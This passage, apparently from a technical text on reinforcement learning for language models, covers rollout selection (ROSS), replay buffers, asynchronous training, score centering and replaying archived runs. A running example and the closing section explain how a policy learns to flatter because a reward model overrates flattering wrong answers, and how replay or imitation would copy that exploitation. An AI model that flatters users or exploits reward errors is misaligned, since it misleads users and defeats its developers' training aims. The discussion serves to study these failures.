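RAFT discards its examples after each round, but a policy can forget solutions it found earlier. For example, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *ROSS*, sampled eight answers to one maths problem at each of five points in a training run, and 1, 3, 2, 0 and 0 of them were correct. In one early answer, the model counted 1,024 possibilities, noticed that it had missed a constraint and corrected the count to 1,007. In a later answer, it made the same mistake and did not correct it.

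Their method fine-tunes the final policy on rollouts stored during its own reinforcement learning:

1. A program checks the results and keeps the successful rollouts.
2. Another language model, GLM-5.2, reads each one and marks the parts worth imitating. If no sound solution can be extracted, it rejects the rollout.
3. The policy trains on the marked parts only, although it still sees the full text before them.

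In the example, the policy would have the wrong count in its context but train only on the correction. GLM-5.2 writes none of the training text. For the maths run, the process kept 27,848 of 35,700 correct rollouts and excluded roughly a tenth of their text, mostly mistakes that the policy later corrected. In the programming run it excluded about a quarter, mostly unnecessary exploration.

The researchers tested a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. The rewards for maths and programming came from checkable results, not a learned reward model.

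| Further training | Maths | Programming | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 42.1% | 64.2% |
| More reinforcement learning | 75.4% | 42.3% | not reported |
| All correct rollouts | 76.0% | 40.8% | 65.2% |
| Selected rollouts, whole text | 76.3% | 43.0% | not reported |
| Selected rollouts, selected parts (ROSS) | 77.0% | 44.2% | 68.4% |

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real problems in software projects, and the policy tested on it came from a separate training run. Training on every correct rollout made the model worse at programming, so a correct result alone didn't make a rollout worth training on. The maths gains are small and come from three competitions. Xiong and colleagues had left a similar competition out of their tests because its 30 problems gave very noisy results.

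Another test fine-tuned the original model, before any reinforcement learning, on the same selected parts. It scored 77.1% on maths, about the same as the 77.0% reached from the trained policy. On these benchmarks, the stored rollouts were enough to reproduce the benefit of the reinforcement learning that had generated them. But the selection also relied on GLM-5.2's judgement, which further reinforcement learning didn't use.

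Selecting parts of a response could also be useful in RLHF. In the Great Wall example, a reviewer that identified the invented quotation in answer D could exclude it and keep the rest. Padding and tone can't be checked against facts, so developers would have to compare the reviewer's choices with people's.

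## Storing outputs and replaying them in later updates

ROSS, described in the previous section, reuses stored rollouts after reinforcement learning has ended. Developers can also reuse them while the policy is still training, so that each rollout contributes to several updates. Researchers call this experience replay, and it is an old idea in reinforcement learning. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, trained on random samples from a large store of its past moves. It was learning to estimate the value of each move, so it didn't matter much which version of the program had made the move. This matters more for a language model trained with a policy gradient, because that gradient is an average over the current policy's own responses.

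### What goes into a replay buffer

A replay buffer stores past rollouts. Each entry usually holds the prompt, the response, its score or advantage, the probability of each token when the policy generated it, and the training step number.

Stored advantages go out of date as the policy changes. A reward model can rescore an old response, but a GRPO advantage compares a response with the rest of its group. Updating it would require generating a new group from the current policy, and replay is meant to reduce how many responses are generated.

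The simplest rule for removing entries is to give the buffer a fixed capacity and delete the oldest entries when it is full. The maximum age then depends on how fast new rollouts arrive. A buffer of 10,000 rollouts keeps each one for ten steps if every step adds 1,000, but for twenty steps if every step adds 500. An age limit avoids this dependence by deleting every entry after a set number of steps.

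Developers also have to decide how to combine old and new rollouts. They can put them all in one pool and draw each batch from it, but then some new rollouts may never be used for training. Or they can train on every new rollout and add some old ones, so that each update still contains plenty of on-policy data.

### Replaying the rollouts with the largest advantages

Yoo and colleagues built a buffer for GRPO and tested it on maths problems, with a program marking each answer right (+1) or wrong (−1). After a warm-up of 20 steps without replay, each training step goes like this:

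1. The policy writes groups of answers to new problems, and the program drops any group whose answers all have the same mark.
2. The program draws old rollouts from the buffer, half as many as the new ones that remain.
3. The policy trains on both, with PPO's clipped ratio calculated from the saved probabilities.
4. The new rollouts go into the buffer, and the program deletes any that are more than ten steps old.

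The chance of drawing a rollout from the buffer is proportional to the square root of the absolute value of its advantage. In a group of eight with one right answer, that answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38, so the right answer is about 2.6 times as likely to be drawn as any particular wrong one. The buffer stores rollouts individually, so the program can replay the rare right answer without the other seven.

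The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3 model. "Simple replay" draws whole groups at random from a single pool.

| Parameters | GRPO without replay | Simple replay | Replay by size of advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 11.2% | 11.3% | 11.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 15.9% | 15.8% | 16.5% |
| 4 billion | 27.8% | 26.9% | 29.4% |

Each figure is an average over three training runs. The 0.6-point gains for the two smaller models are large compared with the variation between runs. The 1.7-point gain for the largest model is less certain, since the standard deviation across its replay runs was 2.25 points. There is stronger evidence that replay helped the largest model find a right answer at least once in several attempts (8 or 16, depending on the benchmark). The rate at which it did so rose from 42.0% to 48.9%.

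Further tests covered each part of the design, with one run per setting. Raising the age limit from 10 to 60 steps reduced the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 16.6% to 15.3%, slightly worse than with no replay. More than 99% of the token ratios were still inside PPO's clipping limits, so clipping did very little to protect the policy from stale data. Drawing from a single pool instead of keeping all the new rollouts hardly affected the smallest model's accuracy, but it lowered the largest model's to 23.5%, compared with 26.7% without replay.

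Replay also makes each update take more compute, because the policy trains on more text. When the 4-billion-parameter replay run had trained on as many tokens as the ordinary run did in total, it was 0.75 points ahead on the four competition benchmarks and had used only 86% as many problems. So the gain there didn't come only from extra training.

A single run with an 8-billion-parameter model and smaller batches showed no gain. Perhaps that model already solved so many of the problems that few rare right answers were left to replay.

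Yoo and colleagues didn't test learned reward models. Choosing rollouts by advantage looks riskier with them, because the rule that replays rare correct answers in maths can also replay rare answers that the reward model overrates. In the Great Wall example, the reward model's worst mistake is overrating the flattering answer C, which the starting policy rarely writes. C therefore has an advantage of 2.4, compared with 0.7 for the plain answer A, and each stored C would be about 1.9 times as likely to be replayed as each stored A.

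### Generating and training at the same time

Developers also train on old rollouts to save time. In the ordinary loop, the policy writes a batch, trains on it, and only then starts the next one. If a batch takes five minutes to write and three to train on, each step takes eight minutes. In asynchronous training, one set of machines trains on the last batch while another writes the next, so a step takes five minutes. However, every batch then comes from a slightly older version of the policy than the one being trained.

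In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how old the responses could be before performance suffered. This is the main test of stale rollouts in ordinary RLHF, where a learned reward model provides the labels. Of the algorithms they compared, online DPO, which trains on pairs of responses written during training, was most robust to responses from earlier versions of the policy. Larger policies were also more robust than smaller ones. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to follow instructions, the asynchronous run was 40% faster than the ordinary one and reached the same final performance. Other ways of saving compute in asynchronous training reduced performance somewhat.

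DPO's tolerance for older outputs makes sense because its loss applies to any pair of responses, and a label ranking A above B is just as valid if an older policy generated both.

Asynchronous training saves waiting time, but it doesn't by itself get more updates out of each rollout. How stale the rollouts become depends on the task. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) points out that some attempts at a programming task finish in minutes while others take hours or even days. By the time the slow ones finish, the policy may have been updated many times.

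Importance weights are the standard correction, but they get noisier as the policy moves away from the one that wrote the stored responses. In the Great Wall example, the newer policy writes C 20% of the time, and a hundred stored responses from the starting policy are equivalent to about 67 fresh ones, measured by effective sample size. For the β = 0.5 policy, which writes C 40% of the time, they are equivalent to only about 27.

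Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a collapse in this effective sample size reliably predicted noisy updates on maths, reasoning and tool-use tasks. Their method makes smaller updates when the effective sample size falls, and also changes the baseline to reduce the noise. They report stable training on rollouts up to 128 steps old, far beyond the ten steps that worked best for Yoo and colleagues, though the two methods differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) also suggests that old data can be useful. It reports that a simple method which reuses earlier samples matched or beat GRPO on competition maths and programming, and needed far fewer samples.

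### Removing the drift

In practice, developers cap large importance weights to control the noise, and capping them brings back some of the error that the weights were supposed to remove. Marek and Ryabinin split the uncorrected update into two parts. At any point in a response,

average update = (average reward) × (average gradient) + (covariance of reward and gradient)

The gradient here is the gradient of the next token's log-probability under the current policy, and the averages are over what the older policy would generate. The useful learning comes from the covariance, because it depends on which tokens led to higher rewards. The first part, which Marek and Ryabinin call drift, depends only on the average reward. It is zero when the policy being trained also generates the outputs, because the average gradient is then zero. Otherwise it pushes the policy in a direction unrelated to which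 token was better.

Suppose a program marks A and B right and C wrong, and the policy is right 80% of the time. A wrong answer then has an advantage of 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. After the opening "What a sharp observation", the older policy continues with "yes" 90% of the time and "indeed" 10%. Both lead to the same wrong answer, so there is nothing to learn from the choice. But suppose the current policy has slipped to 92% and 8%. If the policy stores one adjustable number per token, the average push on "yes" is

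−0.8 × (0.90 − 0.92) = +0.016

and the push on "indeed" is −0.016. "Yes" was already too common compared with the older policy, and the update makes it more common still. After an opening that usually leads to a right answer, the advantage is positive and the drift goes the other way, back towards the older policy. GRPO's baseline doesn't prevent either effect. The advantages average zero over all the responses to a prompt, but not over the responses that share a particular opening.

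In live training, the program then copies the new weights to the machines that generate the next rollouts, so the error carries over and can grow at each step.

Score centering, Marek and Ryabinin's method, subtracts the average gradient at every point, which cancels the drift. ("Score" here is the statistical term for the gradient of a log-probability, not a reward-model score.) The correction doesn't depend on which token the older policy chose, so it doesn't add the same noise as an importance weight.

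Calculating the average gradient exactly requires more storage because it uses the older policy's probability for every possible next token, not only for the one sampled. Qwen3 models have a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so storing these probabilities for a batch of 1,024 long rollouts would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin save the probabilities of the 128 most likely tokens at each point and use the current policy's probabilities to estimate the rest. In their tests, this worked as well as the exact version and added less than 1% to the running time.

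In one experiment, the policy that generates the rollouts was updated only once every 64 steps. Score centering combined with capped or masked importance weights worked best, and better than score centering alone. This is expected, because score centering removes the drift but still measures the covariance on the older policy's responses. These tests used a 0.6-billion-parameter model and short responses, with deliberately severe staleness so that problems would show up quickly.

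### Why repeating an entire run fails

In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths problems for 1,000 steps and saved every rollout in order, 4,096 per step and about 4.1 million in all. A program marked each answer 1 for right or 0 for wrong. Their algorithm, MaxRL, resembles GRPO but gives more weight to problems that the policy rarely solves.

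They then tried to repeat the run from the archive, starting with the same base model and applying the same updates to the saved rollouts in the same order. Identical arithmetic would reproduce the original policy exactly, but small numerical differences arise. The replayed policy's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose at first and then fell almost to zero by step 100. With importance weights capped at 2, its accuracy kept up with the original policy's until about step 600, then dropped sharply and only partly recovered.

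To see why, let π be the policy that wrote a saved batch, π̂ the replayed policy and p the share of π's answers that are right. For one problem, the average update is

w × average over π of [ (r − p) × gradient of ln π̂ ]

where r is the mark and w is the weight that the algorithm gives the problem (1/p for MaxRL).

Only right answers contribute to the r part. They make up a share p of the total, so the r part equals p times the average gradient over right answers. Let π⁺ be the distribution of π's right answers. Since the archive is fixed, raising the average of ln π̂ over π⁺ is the same as lowering KL(π⁺ ‖ π̂).

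The baseline subtracts p times the average gradient over all of π's answers, right and wrong. Lowering the average of ln π̂ over π raises KL(π ‖ π̂). The whole update therefore tries to increase

w × p × [ −KL(π⁺ ‖ π̂) + KL(π ‖ π̂) ]

The first term pulls the policy being trained towards the right answers. The second, which comes entirely from the baseline, pushes it away from the policy that generated the data. When the two policies are identical, the second divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and it causes no trouble in ordinary on-policy training. Once the policies differ slightly, the second term can widen the difference at every update.

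With the flattering opening, only the second term affects the choice between "yes" and "indeed", because no right answer begins with "What a sharp observation". That term is the push away from the archived policy, and it is the same 0.016 as before. In live training, the next batch comes from the current policy, but in replay the archived outputs stay the same however far the replayed policy has moved from them.

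Sheng and colleagues measured this gap with a 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 model on school maths problems. As accuracy collapsed, the KL divergence between the archived and replayed policies grew by several orders of magnitude. Score centering reduced the drift, but even combined with importance weights, it didn't stop the replayed policy from eventually falling behind the original.

### Imitating the rollouts instead

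The remedy was simpler than the method that failed. Sheng and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on the saved responses, right and wrong alike, without using the marks. They made one update per batch, in the original order. This is maximum likelihood training, the same procedure as supervised fine-tuning, and its loss is

−average over π of ln π̂ = KL(π ‖ π̂) + a constant

So it reduces the divergence that the baseline had been increasing. In the example, the push on "yes" is now 0.90 − 0.92 = −0.02, which moves the replayed policy back towards the archived one.

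A policy can improve by imitating wrong answers because the marks in the original run have already changed how often each kind of answer appears. Suppose reinforcement learning has cut the share of padded responses from 45% to 30% by some step. A policy that learns to match a batch from that step will pad less, although nothing in the data labels padding as bad. The policy learns nothing on average from the first batch, because the base model wrote it. The first improvement appears in the second batch, so the imitating policy stays about one step behind the original run.

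The table compares the policy trained with replay to the original. Each gap is the percentage-point difference in their chances of getting at least one right answer in k attempts, averaged over values of k from 1 to 32. GPQA-Diamond contains difficult science questions, and Knights and Knaves contains logic puzzles about who is lying.

| Benchmark | Final gap, base model | Average gap during replay | Final gap, full archive | Final gap, last batch only |
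|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| AIME25 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | – |
| Knights and Knaves | 71.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Knights and Knaves is the most convincing case, because the original policy, which came from a separate run on these puzzles, started with almost no right answers and improved greatly. AIME25, a maths competition, is the least convincing. Its average gap of 1.1 points isn't especially close, since the base model's average gap over the same period was only 2.5. The final results also held for a 4-billion-parameter model on the first three benchmarks, and for runs that used GRPO or a REINFORCE-type algorithm instead of MaxRL.

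### The order of the batches and the last one

Sheng and colleagues next replayed the maths archive in reverse order. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, close to the original policy's final result, then fell back to about 57% as the batches got older. With random order, accuracy levelled off below the original policy's. All three versions trained on every rollout exactly once, so training on the good rollouts wasn't enough to produce a good final policy. Each policy ended up resembling the rollouts it had trained on most recently.

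That suggests a shortcut for anyone who wants only the final policy. Sheng and colleagues started again from the base model and trained repeatedly on only the last of the 1,000 batches. On Knights and Knaves, this reduced the gap from 71.9 points to 0.9, using 0.1% of the rollouts. On MATH-500, they needed about half of the last batch to match the result from all of it. On Minerva, another maths benchmark, 64 rollouts were nearly enough.

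Replaying one batch worked less well for SmolLM2. Its base model was 22.6 points behind the policy after reinforcement learning. Training it on the last batch cut the gap to 5.2 points, the last five batches to 3.0 and the last fifty to 0.9. Each SmolLM2 batch held 32,768 rollouts, eight times as many as in the Qwen runs, so the remaining gap wasn't simply due to a small batch. A policy trained to find its way through mazes also needed several batches. It solved a maze on the first attempt 25.2% of the time after the original run, 15.7% after replay of the last batch and 24.7% after replay of the last ten.

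Sheng and colleagues conclude that much of the work in reinforcement learning goes into finding a better mix of responses, and that learning this mix is comparatively easy once it exists. The first run is still necessary, because the last batch is good only as a result of the 999 updates before it. Replay therefore reduces the computation needed to train a second policy, but not the first.

### Combining specialists and training a smaller model

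A second policy can be used to combine skills. Sheng and colleagues took the archives of two specialists, one trained on maths and one on Knights and Knaves, and trained a new policy on the last batch from each in turn. The usual alternative is to merge the specialists' weights, either by averaging them or with a method such as TIES-Merging, which keeps only the largest changes and resolves conflicts between them. The table gives accuracy on a single attempt.

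| Policy | Six maths benchmarks | Knights and Knaves |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Maths specialist | 46.4% | 3.4% |
| Puzzle specialist | 43.5% | 69.7% |
| Average of the specialists' weights | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| TIES-Merging | 46.1% | 64.1% |
| Replay of both last batches | 46.4% | 68.3% |

The puzzle column matters more here because training on puzzles alone already produced most of the improvement in maths. Replay came within 1.4 points of the puzzle specialist. Its lead over TIES-Merging reversed with 32 attempts per puzzle, where the merged model solved 95.5% and the replayed one 94.1%.

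In *REGEN*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) also combine specialists using the specialists' training records, but they keep the rewards. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, programming and instruction following, and logged about 800,000 rollouts, each with its prompt, response, reward and a single number for the probability of the whole response. They then balanced the right and wrong responses to each prompt and used the remaining 140,000 rollouts to train one model by reinforcement learning.

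One likely reason this run didn't collapse is that Chen and colleagues multiply the push against a wrong response by an importance weight of at most 1. The weight falls towards zero as the new model becomes less likely to write that response, so the push fades. Right responses keep their full weight. The combined model was nearly as accurate as one trained with a standard method in which the specialists supervise a student's new responses, and training it took much less compute because it required no new responses.

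Sheng and colleagues also used the 1.7-billion-parameter model's archive of maths rollouts to train a 0.6-billion-parameter model. On MATH-500 and Minerva, training on either the full archive or only the last batch worked about as well as ordinary distillation, which trains the smaller model on fresh responses from the finished larger one. On two harder competition sets, training on the last batch did worse than distillation when the model had many attempts at each problem, perhaps because a single batch contains less variety.

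### Replay when the reward model is wrong

Sheng and colleagues based all rewards on automatic checks against known answers, and their language models had at most 4 billion parameters. Their results therefore don't show that the method would work for large models or for ordinary RLHF.

With a learned reward model, imitation would probably also copy any behavior that exploits the reward model's errors. This is an inference from how the method works, and they didn't test it. At β = 0.5 in the Great Wall example, 40% of the policy's responses are flattering and wrong. A final batch of 4,096 responses to that question would contain about 1,600 Cs, and a new policy trained to match it would also flatter 40% of the time. Correcting the reward model afterwards wouldn't help, because the method doesn't use it. Developers would first have to rescore the saved responses and remove the bad ones, which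 would make the method the same as the filtered fine-tuning described in the previous section.

The same results suggest that developers could make better use of such an archive by stopping the replay at a batch from before the policy began to go wrong, because the policy ends up resembling the batches it trained on last. The reward model's scores can't identify that batch, since they keep rising throughout the run. Developers could find it by asking people to compare a few hundred responses from different points in the run, if they had saved the text.
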